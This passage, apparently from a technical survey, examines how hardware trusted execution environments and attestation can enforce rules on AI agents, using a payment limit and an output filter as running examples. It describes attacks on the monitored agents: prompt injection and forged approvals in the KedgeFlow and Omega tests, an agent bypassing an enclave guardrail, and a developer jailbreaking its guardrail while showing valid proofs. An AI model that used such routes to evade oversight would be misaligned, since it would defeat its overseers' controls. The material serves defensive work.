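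TDX marks each line of protected memory with an extra bit. If the hypervisor reads such a line, it gets zeros. If it writes to one, the bit changes, and the processor detects the change the next time the VM reads the line. The TDX Module then shuts the VM down permanently. An attacker could use such a write to destroy the record of approvals, but not to insert a false one.

Another difference is in the measurements. One register records the VM's initial contents, and four others record software and settings that load later:

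new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ added data)

Software in the VM can add to these four registers but cannot set them to a value of its choice. The payment VM could add a hash of its policy file before using the file. The attestation would then reflect the file's $50,000 limit, even if the file was not part of the VM's initial contents.

| | SGX | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Part of an application | A whole VM | A whole VM |
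| What measures the initial code | The main processor | The AMD Secure Processor | The TDX Module |
| What guards the memory mapping | The processor's table of enclave pages | The RMP and the VM's own validation | The TDX Module's private page tables |
| What signs the evidence | Intel's quoting enclave | The AMD Secure Processor | Intel's quoting enclave |

TDX depends on SGX for its quoting enclave, so a TDX VM's trusted computing base includes both. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) notes that each trusted component has a security version number, which helps relying parties reject outdated ones. Intel publishes the TDX Module's source code, but Cheng and colleagues point out that users must still trust that the signed program was built from that code.

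### Keeping the agent away from the enforcement point

A confidential VM keeps out the host, but it doesn't automatically separate the programs inside it. If the payment agent runs in the same VM as the enforcement point and hostile code gains administrator rights there, that code can read the bank key. The attestation would still look correct, because the measurement describes the VM at launch.

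The simplest solution is to run the agent in another VM. SEV-SNP also offers four privilege levels within a VM, separate from the usual division between the kernel and applications. Software at the highest level can deny lower levels access to particular pages, and the processor enforces this through the RMP. The company could run the enforcement point at the highest level and the agent and its operating system at a lower one, so that even an attacker who controlled that kernel could not read the bank key.

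AMD designed this top level for small security services, so it would suit a simple payment check better than a large policy engine. Requests from the lower levels pass through the hypervisor, which could return control to the agent without running the enforcement point. The agent's system can detect this because its request is still marked as pending.

### Extending the boundary to the model

The payment rule does not require a protected model, because the agent cannot pay anyone without the bank key. But an output filter does, because the host could otherwise read the model's answers before they reach the filter, or copy the model's weights and run it elsewhere without the filter. Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), outside the CPU's protected memory, so the GPU must be protected too.

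NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode to prevent this. The GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA and locks interfaces that could expose data. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the NVIDIA driver in the confidential VM and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive keys for their communications. On the H100, they exchange data through shared memory that the host can read, so they encrypt the data first.

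The GPU also produces its own attestation. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how the GPU signs a report containing a nonce, with certificates that lead back to NVIDIA. The report can show that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, but not which program on the CPU is sending it work or receiving the model's answers.

The CPU's attestation has to supply that information. The driver holds the keys for communicating with the GPU, so if it ran in an ordinary VM, the host could read them from memory and decrypt the traffic. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) therefore lists a CPU TEE, such as SEV-SNP or TDX, as a requirement for the H100's confidential mode.

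CPU and GPU evidence can be combined in two ways. In the system described by *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote relying party verifies a TDX quote together with the GPU's report. In Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which supports AI features that handle private messages, the confidential VM instead checks the GPU's report against reference values from NVIDIA and shuts down if they don't match. If the measured code includes that check, a relying party that verifies the CPU's attestation also has evidence about the GPU.

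An output filter can use this protection the way the payment check uses the bank key. The model's owner encrypts the weights and releases the decryption key only to a confidential VM whose measurement includes the filter, so an operator who removes the filter cannot decrypt the weights. This could bind a cloud company or a customer that hosts someone else's model, but not a developer, which would already have an unencrypted copy unless the weights had been inside a TEE since the start of training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest such an arrangement for models with dangerous capabilities.

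NVIDIA's H100 GPU doesn't encrypt its own memory or NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Meta accepts both risks for now, partly because NVLink is so fast and nobody sells equipment for intercepting it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

### What the host can still do

SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX do not prevent the host from delaying the enforcement point, stopping it, or starving it of memory, processor time or network access. Intel writes that protecting a VM against denial of service by the hypervisor "is not a security objective" of TDX. Asad and colleagues likewise say, in discussing SEV-SNP, that no design can guarantee availability against someone who controls the power switch.

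Delaying messages to the payment enforcement point can do more harm than stopping it, which only stops payments. If the manager lowers the limit to $200 or withdraws an approval, the host could block that message while letting payments through, and the enforcement point would keep applying the old rule. To prevent this, the enforcement point could require a recent signed confirmation of its policy and refuse all payments when the confirmation expires.

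Logging has a similar weakness, because the host could cut the connection to an outside log while leaving the one to the bank open. The enforcement point should therefore sign a payment only after the outside log confirms that it has received the record. This slows every payment, and if the log fails, all payments stop. Such delays and outages may be acceptable for invoices but not for a busy chat service.

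The enforcement point also cannot rely on the host's clock to enforce a daily limit, because an attacker could move the clock forward to midnight and start the next day's allowance early. Newer AMD processors give a VM a timer that the hypervisor cannot influence. Meta sets each VM's clock from an authenticated time service at startup and then relies on this timer.

As with AWS Nitro Enclaves, restarting the enforcement point erases a daily total held only in memory. The host could also start a second copy with its own daily total. Both copies would have the approved measurement, so a key server that checked nothing else would give the bank key to both. Keeping the total at the bank would prevent both attacks.

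## What can an outsider verify, and what does valid evidence leave unproved?

In the payment example, the relying party might be the bank, deciding whether to accept the enforcement point's signing key, or a regulator who wants to know whether the company applies the $500 limit. Evidence from a hardware TEE can show either of them which program a genuine processor loaded and whether outsiders could inspect it, but not whether the limit is sensible or whether the company also pays suppliers by some other route.

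### The relying party's checklist

| Check | What a relying party could accept without it |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead back to the hardware maker's root key | A report from a simulated enclave, signed with a developer's own key |
| The firmware is recent and nobody has revoked the certificates | A report from a processor with a known flaw |
| The debug flag is off | A genuine enclave whose memory an administrator can read and change |
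| The measurement matches the approved program | A genuine enclave running a program with a $50,000 limit |
| Independent builders get the same measurement from the source code | A program that differs from the source code the regulator read |
| The policy and settings match the approved ones | The approved program with somebody else's policy |
| The report contains the relying party's fresh nonce | An old report, from before the company changed the program |
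| The evidence and the connection belong to the same machine | A genuine report about one machine while another receives the secrets |

A simulated enclave can forge everything in a report except a signature that traces back to the hardware maker, so a verifier can detect it only by checking that signature. A debug enclave on Intel SGX passes the signature check, and a verifier can detect it only by checking the debug flag.

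Many computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records measurements as the machine starts. According to *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, an essay by a practitioner, the large cloud companies give their virtual machines a TPM emulated in software. Measurements from an emulated TPM may be accurate, but they are only as trustworthy as whoever runs and protects the emulator.

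The nonce assures only the party that chose it that the report is fresh. An auditor who reads a stored report a year later has to trust that somebody else picked a fresh number at the time. One report is also weak evidence about the rest of the year, because the company could run the approved program for the inspection and a different one the next day. A signing key that never leaves the enclave is better evidence, because each payment signed with it must have come through the approved program.

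Everything on this list assumes that nobody can extract the hardware's secrets. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged Intel TDX attestation reports with a small device attached to the memory, so an owner with physical access may be able to pass every check dishonestly.

### Reproducible builds

The measurement is a hash, so nobody can read a payment limit from it. The relying party has to compare the hash with an expected value, and it needs a source for that value.

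If the company supplies the expected measurement, a match shows only that the company is running the program that produces that measurement. Suppose the company gives the regulator source code with a $500 limit, but builds the program from a version that exempts one supplier and sends the regulator the measurement of that version. The attestation is genuine and the measurement matches, but the regulator has approved a program whose source code it has never seen.

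A *reproducible build* closes this gap. Developers set up the build so that the same source code always produces the same program, bit for bit. This takes some work because ordinary build tools often insert the date or a folder name, and different compiler versions produce different code. The regulator, or a laboratory it trusts, can then build the program itself, calculate the measurement and compare it with the one in the attestation.

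To verify a confidential VM, the outsider needs everything that goes into the measurement. If the cloud provider supplies the firmware and doesn't publish its source, the outsider has to take that part on trust. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* describes a similar problem with TPMs, where the hardware that produces measurements is widespread but the infrastructure for checking them isn't.

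A reproducible build connects the running program to its source code, but somebody still has to read and understand that code. This is feasible for a small payment check but not for a whole confidential VM.

### Settings that arrive after the measurement

The initial measurement does not cover files that a program reads later. *SinClave* (2023) describes a "reuse" attack that exploits this gap through the way a program handles its configuration. The service's owner can't detect the manipulation through attestation.

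*SinClave* discusses two earlier remedies. One puts the configuration inside the measured program, but this reveals any secrets the configuration contains. The other puts the owner's cryptographic identity in the program, which accepts only configurations that the owner has signed. This requires a different program for each owner, so it doesn't fit the usual ways of distributing software. The first remedy suits the payment rule, because the $500 limit is not secret.

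*Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from Microsoft's cloud division for running containers in a confidential VM on AMD SEV-SNP. The system can attest to a policy without rebuilding the program. The customer writes an execution policy that lists every permitted action, including which container files the VM may load. When the VM starts, the host supplies a hash of the policy, which it can't change afterwards. The AMD Secure Processor includes the hash in every later attestation report. Software inside the VM refuses any command from the host that the policy doesn't allow.

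The host could supply the hash of a laxer policy at the start, but the report would include that hash. A key server that checks both the VM's measurement and the policy hash would refuse to release the keys. Johnson and colleagues found that enforcing the policy added less than 1% to running times. Their design, which is the basis of a commercial Azure service, addresses the problem of two different containers sharing one attestation.

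### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

Relying parties usually check evidence over a network, just before sending a secret to the machine that the evidence describes. Many use *attested TLS*, which adds TEE evidence to Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys and the server normally proves its identity with a certificate. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid identity and valid evidence are not enough if they belong to different machines.

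*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports *diversion attacks* on two versions of attested TLS, one from Intel and one proposed to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. Both versions replace the server's usual certificate with TEE evidence, so the client checks what software the server runs but not whose server it is.

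Suppose a key server is about to send the bank key to the payment enforcement point, which should be the approved program on the company's cloud machine. An attacker who controls the network route diverts the connection to another machine, which can be anywhere in the world. The attack also requires a compromised TEE, such as a machine whose attestation key the attacker has extracted (Sardar, 2025). With that key, the attacker can produce acceptable evidence for any program, so the server sends the bank key to the attacker. Sardar and colleagues conclude that one compromised TEE could endanger every attested TLS connection.

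In a *relay attack*, the genuine enforcement point produces the evidence, but the client's connection ends at the attacker's machine, which passes the evidence along. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) analyses seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake, using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks.

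They defined three levels of protection. At level 1, the evidence is specific to the secret that the two sides first agree on. At level 2, it is specific to the key that protects the client's last handshake message. Level 3 ties it to the key that encrypts the client's data afterwards, which would include the bank key. Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697 of CVSS 7.5)*, gives the results:

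| What the evidence includes | Level reached | Where developers used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The client's TLS nonce | None | Meta's AI system, in an earlier specification |
| 2. A separate attestation nonce | None | – |
| 3. An "early exporter", a value derived from the client's first message | 1 | – |
| 4. The server's public key | None | – |
| 5. Attestation nonce and early exporter | 1 | – |
| 6. Attestation nonce and public key | None | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype |
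| 7. Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | 1 | A version of the IETF proposal |

All seven were vulnerable to relay attacks. The researchers' own method reached level 2, and they doubt that any method confined to the handshake can reach level 3 without further assumptions.

Some methods are harder to attack than others. With the first method, an attacker on the network only has to pass the nonce to a genuine TEE and the evidence back to the client. With the fourth, the attacker also needs the private key that matches the server's public key. The simplified attestation formula for hardware TEEs has the same form as the sixth method, and it protects the bank key only while the private key stays secret.

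A report can be correct even if the private key is easy to guess, because the hardware doesn't check how the VM generated it. *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors. Some of their random-number instructions could return poor random values while signalling success, so software that relied on them might generate a predictable key.

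### What CVE-2026-33697 covers

The relay research led to an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), names only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. It states that an attacker must first extract the server's temporary TLS key, through physical access, a side channel or an attack on the processor's speculative execution. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* mixed the relay attacks with the diversion attacks and linked the entry to Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and to Contrast, neither of which the NVD record names.

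Sardar and colleagues say the other products had the same weakness, and Contrast has since received its own catalogue entries. By 26 November 2026, Cocos AI had moved to attestation after the handshake, the Consortium had archived its prototype, and the IETF proposal had been withdrawn. The researchers listed Contrast and Meta's system as still vulnerable. In a talk also called *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar notes that an outside security review of Meta's system missed the relay attacks.

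Sardar compares the score of 7.5 with scores of 4.0 to 5.9 for several recent attacks on TEE hardware, and concludes that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison supports this conclusion less than it appears to, because an attacker might first need one of those hardware attacks to extract the TLS key. The proofs about the seven methods don't depend on the scores, and are strong evidence that a valid report inside a handshake does not identify the machine at the other end.

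Sardar prefers to fix this by attesting after the handshake, when the final encryption keys exist. Sardar, who co-wrote the proposal, believes this can reach level 3, but its formal analysis was still under way at the time of the talk. In 2024, Sardar had recommended attesting during the handshake, citing formal verification and the extra delay of attesting afterwards. A relying party should therefore ask exactly which properties a formal analysis covered.

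*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding proof that a machine belongs to a trustworthy organization, on whose premises physical attacks are infeasible. This would stop a diversion to a machine on an attacker's own premises. It would do much less for a regulator who suspects the organization itself, because the proof would only confirm that the organization owns the machine.

### Signed receipts and correct decisions

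Attestation identifies a program, but a regulator may also want a record of what the program decided about each payment. A *policy-decision receipt* is a signed record of one decision. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) presents a prototype that issues these receipts for AI requests.

The prototype checks a request against the policy, gives the decision a sequence number, writes it to a log and signs a receipt. The record identifies the exact policy text by its hash. The software later groups the records into signed batches, each linked to the one before. An auditor who has a receipt can demand the matching record and proof that it belongs to a batch. The auditor must get the verification key from a separate source, because a forger could supply a false key along with a false signature.

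Each receipt also shows whether the record had reached permanent storage when the prototype issued it. If the program releases a payment first and saves the record afterwards, a crash in between erases the evidence. Beshane measured what it costs to wait, on a desktop-class Apple processor with four worker threads:

| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | 0.9 microseconds | 1,718,000 |
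| Signed receipt, record may not survive a crash | 142 microseconds | 27,200 |
| Signed receipt after saving the record | 16 milliseconds | about 240 |

A company that pays invoices could easily accept 16 milliseconds. A busy output filter might need many machines or have to use receipts whose records could be lost in a crash.

Even a permanently stored receipt does not prove that the program applied the policy correctly. As Beshane explains, a signature proves only that a trusted key signed a statement. If the company replaces the payment check but keeps the signing key, it can issue a valid receipt for a $5,000 payment that nobody approved, just as it could sign a false log entry. Beshane assumes that nobody replaces the program, so the prototype's guarantees do not cover this attack.

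Beshane names two possible remedies, trusted execution and cryptographic proofs of the computation itself. If the payment check ran in a hardware TEE and generated its signing key there, the regulator could link each receipt to a measured program. An earlier version of the design relied on cryptographic proofs, but its prototype contained only a dummy proof circuit, since removed.

A receipt from a TEE would still depend on the information the program received. Beshane's prototype records the user, the model and the time as the caller states them, without checking them. The holder of the signing key could also keep two versions of the log, both of which would verify, and show one to the bank and the other to the regulator. The bank and the regulator would discover this only if they compared what they had seen, or if an outside witness recorded every batch.

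### A wrong policy, correctly enforced

Even if checks confirm that the hardware is genuine, the program is the approved one, and it applies its policy without error, the policy itself may still be wrong.

He and Yu (2026) tested this case in *KedgeFlow*. The KedgeFlow system controls AI agents that change a company's computer systems. A trusted controller checks each proposed action against a policy and issues a signed grant for that exact action and target. A separate gateway holds the target's credentials. It compares the agent's request with the grant, marks the grant as used and only then sends the request. In the payment example, a grant might permit one payment of $5,000 to one named supplier.

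He and Yu ran twelve tests with a scripted attacker in place of the agent:

| Tests | Attempt | Changes made |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Instructions in a document, or a forged approval in a tool's reply, call for an unauthorised action | 0 |
| 4 | The agent gets a valid grant, then alters the request or the grant, or uses a grant meant for another gateway | 0 |
| 2 | The agent calls the gateway with no grant or an invalid one | 0 |
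| 1 | The agent sends 32 requests at once with the same grant | 1 |
| 1 | The agent repeats a request after losing the reply | 1 |
| 1 | The agent requests a harmful action that a lax policy permits | 1 |
| 1 | The attacker tries three direct routes to the target | 0 |

In one test, the agent asked to take a server out of service when the server should have stayed in use, and the policy, which He and Yu had deliberately made lax, allowed it. The controller issued a valid grant, the gateway verified it and the target made the change. Attestation of the gateway and a receipt for the decision would both have been accurate, because no component malfunctioned.

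The tests ran on one workstation with a mock target, so they show how the mechanism behaves, not how often real attacks would succeed. Regardless of the tests' scale, a relying party has to read the policy and decide whether it is adequate, because a hash can't establish that. This is easy for a $500 limit. It is harder for an output filter, which may be a machine-learning classifier, because attestation can identify the classifier without revealing how often it misses harmful text.

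### Routes around the enforcement point

Evidence about an enforcement point covers only the actions that pass through it. He and Yu list the other routes a company has to find and close: direct programming interfaces, command-line credentials, remote sessions, sub-agents, administrators' tools and access tokens inherited from earlier tasks. They add that neither a check inside the agent nor a gateway that merely listens on the same machine closes any of these routes.

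In He and Yu's test, the three direct attempts failed because the target required a credential that only the gateway could obtain. However, the test software also knew that credential, and He and Yu say they did not test whether the operating system would keep it from an attacker. They also treated the list of everyone who could change the target as an assumption. Beshane likewise excludes actions that never reach the prototype.

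Complete mediation therefore depends on the whole company, and the enclave can't attest to it. The payment enforcement point might work perfectly while a manager pays the same supplier through the bank's website. The bank's statements would reveal such payments, as well as false log entries. A regulator should also ask the bank for a list of every key and user that can move money from the account.

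Some rules have no such outside party. If a company runs a second, unfiltered copy of its model, the filter's log will still look complete. To rule this out, the regulator would need control over the model's weights, or some independent way to find out where the company runs them.

### Restoring an old policy

Suppose the company's limit was $5,000 until June, when the regulator had it lowered to $500. The old policy still has a valid signature, so an administrator could restore it without forging anything.

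If the limit is part of the measured program, the relying party can prevent this *rollback* by removing the old measurement from its list. If the limit is in a separate signed file, the enforcement point has to store the latest version number and reject earlier versions. It may lose that number when somebody restarts it or restores a backup.

KedgeFlow numbers its policies and checks the current number just before it sends a request. Its safety proof assumes that nobody can roll back the database that stores these numbers and records which grants the agent has used. Restoring the previous day's copy could make a manager's approval valid again after the agent has used it. He and Yu warn that recovery procedures must preserve the record of used grants. Beshane also leaves rollback out of scope, since an older copy of the whole log is itself valid.

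An outsider can supply the missing memory. For example, the bank could keep the current policy number and refuse payments that carry an earlier one. Receipts held by customers or suppliers can also reveal missing log entries. If a supplier holds a receipt numbered 900 and the company produces a log that ends at 800, the log is out of date or incomplete.

### Harm within the letter of the rule

Rules for single actions can fail when several actions combine. In an example from He and Yu, a service has three servers and needs at least two to stay available. Two agents each get permission to shut down a different server. Each request is reasonable when the controller considers it, but together they leave only one server running. KedgeFlow prevents either agent from changing its target or using its permission twice, but it does not coordinate the two permissions.

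The gateway also does not detect when two grants concern the same business task. If the controller mistakenly issues two grants for one invoice, the gateway accepts both and the company pays twice. A shared record of invoices would prevent this, just as a daily total prevents someone from splitting a large payment into small ones. Each fix covers a pattern that whoever wrote the rule anticipated.

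A single fraudulent invoice for $480 can get through because the amount is under the limit. The enforcement point signs the payment and issues an accurate receipt. To catch the fraud, somebody has to check whether the supplier exists and whether the goods arrived.

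## What has been built to enforce AI rules inside hardware TEEs, and what did it measure?

Researchers have built software that enforces AI rules in AWS Nitro Enclaves, in confidential VMs on AMD and Intel processors, and on stand-ins for a new type of Arm processor. Most experiments measure speed and cost, or check that the software blocks what it should. Few test attacks on the TEE boundary, so the case that these systems withstand a hostile administrator rests mainly on the security of the underlying hardware.

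### Proof-of-Guardrail

Companies that offer AI agents online often promise that a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs and outputs, checks every response. Users cannot see whether it does. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) propose a way for a developer to prove that a particular open-source guardrail ran before the user got a response, without revealing how the agent works.

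The developer runs the agent, the guardrail and a wrapper program together in a Nitro Enclave. All messages and tool calls go through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to them. The system works as follows:

1. The enclave starts with the wrapper and the guardrail, and the measurement *m* covers both.
2. The developer loads the agent, including its private prompts, as a secret input. The measurement does not cover the agent, so the developer never has to publish it.
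3. A user sends a message *x*. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and gets a response *r*.
4. The wrapper requests an attestation that contains *m* and the value d = Hash(x, r).
5. The user checks the attestation's signature, compares *m* with the measurement of the public source code, and recomputes *d* from the message and the response.

The value *d* ties the attestation to one exchange, so the developer cannot reuse it for a different response. The developer can still send responses without any attestation. The payment enforcement point can block a payment because it holds the bank key, but Proof-of-Guardrail has no comparable control over a chat service. It enforces rules only if users or a regulator refuse to rely on responses without proof. They also have to trust AWS, whose hypervisor isolates and measures the enclave.

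Jin and colleagues built the system for agents running on OpenClaw, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the language model, and deployed one as a chatbot on Telegram. They then simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 trials and the response in another 100. Verification detected every change. The tests confirm that the software checks its hashes and signatures correctly, but any sound hash or signature would catch such changes, so the results are little evidence of how well the system resists other attacks.

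An attack from inside the enclave is more worrying because the agent and the guardrail both run there. If the agent managed to run arbitrary commands, it could bypass the guardrail, and the attestation would still be valid because it doesn't cover the agent. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only prompts from the developer, not executable code.

The enclave also does not contain the language models. One of the two guardrails in the experiments was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The enclave held only the wrapper, the code that called the model through an outside service. The attestation shows that the wrapper requested a classification, but not which model produced it. The wrapper can check that it is connected to the genuine service, but the relying party has to decide whether to trust that service.

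The second guardrail was Loki, an open-source tool that picks out factual claims in a response and checks them by searching the web. Jin and colleagues measured the following average times:

| Step | In the enclave | Without an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 29.7% |
| Response in the content-safety test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20.41 s | 15.96 s | 27.8% |
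| Response in the fact-checking test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 24.8% |
| Producing the attestation | 0.10 s | – | – |

The paper reports an average increase of 34% in response time and attributes the delay to encryption and network proxies. Adding up the steps of each test, including the attestation, gives increases of about 41% and 28%, which also average 34%. The times varied a lot between responses, probably in part because they include calls to outside services, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Verifying an attestation took the user about 5 milliseconds.

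The enclave needed a server that cost $0.192 an hour (about $138 over a 30-day month), while the agent could run without the enclave on a server that cost $0.0104 an hour (about $7.50). The enclave needs a larger server because it has to keep a Linux kernel and all the guardrail's supporting software in memory. The difference would be smaller for a company that already rents a large server for its agent.

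Llama Guard 3, the guardrail in the test, caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was safe. A response can therefore carry a valid proof and still be harmful. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also look for wording that gets past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that jailbreaks its guardrail and then presents valid proofs alongside false advice. They warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as "proof-of-safety".

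### Omega

Omega applies rules to an agent's actions as well as its text. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega's policy language, which controls which tools and other agents an agent may call, with what arguments and how often. A policy can compare an argument with a number, so it could express the $500 payment limit. It can also require the user to approve a call.

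Omega runs many agents, the policy engine, the log and the language model in one AMD SEV-SNP confidential VM, with the model on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. It separates these parts using SEV-SNP's privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the policy engine and log at the next, and the agents and model below them. A trusted counter numbers the log entries so that the host cannot substitute an older log unnoticed.

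Bodea and colleagues tested a prototype on a real AMD server with a real H100. The prototype lacked the isolation between privilege levels, and they ran the tests without the trusted boot process that measures each piece of software as it loads. The hardware therefore protected the VM from the host, but not the policy engine from the agents. To estimate how much running time the isolation would add, they timed a switch between levels at about 0.01 milliseconds and counted how many switches an agent would need. They found that switching would take at most 0.03% of the total running time. This is good evidence that the isolation would add little overhead, but it does not show that the isolation would work.

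For the security tests, the researchers adapted a collection of attacks on agents' tools. They combined malicious instructions with 20 ordinary user requests in each of five scenarios, and repeated the tests ten times with imitation tools:

| Attack | Success without Omega's policy | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending private data to an outsider | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeating a legitimate action, such as a purchase | 90% | 0% |
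| Opening forbidden files | 100% | 0% |
| Using privileged tools | 99.5% | 0% |
| Changing the details of a task, such as the amount of a transfer | 100% | 0%, if the user notices |

Each scenario had its own policy. The policy against repeated purchases, for example, allowed only one purchase. The policy in the last scenario asked the user to confirm the transfer, so it could stop the attack only if the user noticed the wrong amount. All five attacks need only content access, and the policy engine would have blocked the same calls on an ordinary server. The confidential VM matters when the attacker is the cloud operator, which these tests did not simulate.

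The agent did not always complete the user's task even when the policy blocked an attack. With the best of three models, it made the correct tool call for 99% of requests under normal conditions and 71.2% under attack. The policy raised the rate under attack to 81%, because the error message gave the model a chance to try something else. With the weakest model, the rate was 76% under normal conditions and 27.3% under attack with the policy in place.

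A policy check in Omega took 39.8 milliseconds, roughly 400 times the 0.1 milliseconds that Microsoft gives as an upper figure for most checks in its toolkit, but less than 2.5% of the 1.67 seconds the model needed for a request. An agent's turn took on average 36% longer than in containers and 7% longer than in ordinary VMs, both with an unprotected GPU. Bodea and colleagues write in their summary that Omega matches the performance of non-confidential deployments, which is generous given the 36% delay compared with containers.

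Omega could start another agent in roughly 0.1 seconds, whereas in a design that gives each agent its own confidential VM, the VM took about 18 seconds to start. The first attestation takes 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega can reuse these results, so later requests need only about 0.2 seconds to attest the new input and output.

### Airlock and AgenTEE on emulated Arm hardware

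Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is a processor extension for confidential VMs, which Arm calls *realms*. A small piece of trusted firmware controls the realms' memory, so the hypervisor cannot read it. Two systems for AI agents use CCA, but neither has run on a processor that supports it.

*Airlock* separates the agent from the enforcement point more strictly than Omega, by giving each its own confidential VM. The agent's VM has no network connection or disk of its own and can reach the outside world only through a network socket and a file system that the enforcement VM provides. The firmware also stops the agent's VM from sharing memory with the host, so even an attacker who controls its kernel has to send every file and network request through the policy check. A check inside the agent's own system cannot provide this complete mediation.

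The enforcement VM also holds the real credentials. The agent gets fake ones, which the enforcement VM replaces in requests to approved destinations. In the payment example, the agent could have a dummy bank key that is useless anywhere else. The network policy covers only the destination and type of a request, so the company would have to add a check that reads the payment amount.

Airlock holds each new encrypted web connection until an outside ledger, run by Microsoft, has stored a record of it. This wait added 259 milliseconds per connection and 3.8 seconds to an average task.

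The Airlock team writes that no commercial processor with CCA was available at the time, although the same paper lists NVIDIA's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt as CCA-capable platforms. The team instead checked whether the software worked in QEMU, which emulated the CCA instructions, and measured its speed on OpenCCA, an open-source imitation of CCA that runs on a cheap single-board computer, the Radxa Rock 5B+. The board's chip lacks the hardware checks that protect a realm's memory, and OpenCCA imitates the protected mode in software. The prototype is therefore a simulated enclave, although it was designed for a hardware TEE.

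The evaluation used 12 agent tasks, each run six times. Average time rose 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, and reached 95.0 seconds with the outside ledger. Most of that time was spent waiting for the language model. Work done on the board took 33% longer, and the connection between the two VMs carried 51–70% less data per second than an ordinary connection between two programs in one VM. The comparison system also ran in an emulated confidential VM, but with the agent and the enforcement point in the same VM. The 7% is therefore the added time from separating them and excludes the overhead of the confidential VM itself.

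The QEMU tests, like tests in OpenSGX, can show that the components work together and apply the policy as intended, but not how fast they would run on real hardware. The OpenCCA tests give a rough estimate of the extra work the software does when it passes messages between VMs. That estimate could be too high or too low, because a real CCA processor would add memory checks that the board lacks but could also handle some device interrupts more efficiently. Neither kind of test shows that the isolation holds, because both lacked the hardware that would enforce it.

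Airlock also changes the trusted firmware, so a company could use it on a CCA server only if the firmware's supplier adopted those changes. The team says a version for AMD or Intel processors would need that chipmaker's cooperation.

The second system, *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), comes from some of the same researchers. It puts an agent, its language model and outside companies' applications in separate realms on a user's own device, to protect each company's prompts, model weights and credentials from the other companies and from the device's operating system. AgenTEE does not restrict what the agent does, so it enforces no rule like the payment limit. Its structure could be useful for an output filter, which needs a protected model.

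On a similar Radxa board with OpenCCA, AgenTEE took at most 5.14% longer to answer a query than ordinary processes did. The test used two small models and nine queries per setting. Typical answers took from a minute and a half to eight minutes because the board was so slow, which made the delay from passing messages between realms a very small share of the total time. That share would be larger on a phone with a chip designed for AI, so the 5% figure doesn't reliably predict the slowdown on such devices.

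### Access rules inside the measurement

Several AI agents may share a store of information about a user, such as documents, preferences and past conversations. *MemTrust* is a design for protecting such a store from its cloud provider and controlling which agent can read what. For example, a rule might let only a coding assistant see a particular project's code.

*MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) runs the policy engine at the highest privilege level of a SEV-SNP confidential VM, with the databases and AI software at a lower one. The VM's measurement includes the access rules, so if a cloud administrator loosened a rule, the measurement would change and clients would refuse to connect. This closes the gap left when a program reads its settings after the hardware has measured it.

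Legitimate changes to the rules also alter the measurement, so every client needs the new expected value. This is acceptable for a payment limit that changes once a year, but less practical for access rules that change whenever someone starts a project. A separately attested policy hash, as in Microsoft's Parma, is more convenient for such rules.

Like Omega, MemTrust has a prototype on real AMD processors. Zhou and colleagues report an overhead of less than 20% on typical business workloads, and less than a millisecond for a policy check. Setting up a connection with attestation takes 150 to 250 milliseconds, but this happens only once per session.

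The 20% figure does not describe every configuration, because administrators can turn down the protection that hides which parts of the database a search reads. Even when the data is encrypted, the host might learn something from those reads. MemTrust can disguise them by reading decoy records as well, which, according to Zhou and colleagues, requires two to three times the memory bandwidth and reduces the number of searches per second in proportion.

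MemTrust can also send requests to commercial language models outside the TEE, after replacing names, account numbers and other sensitive details with placeholders. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider might still work out what the text is about. The access rules no longer protect the data once it has left the TEE.

### Audits that neither side can see into

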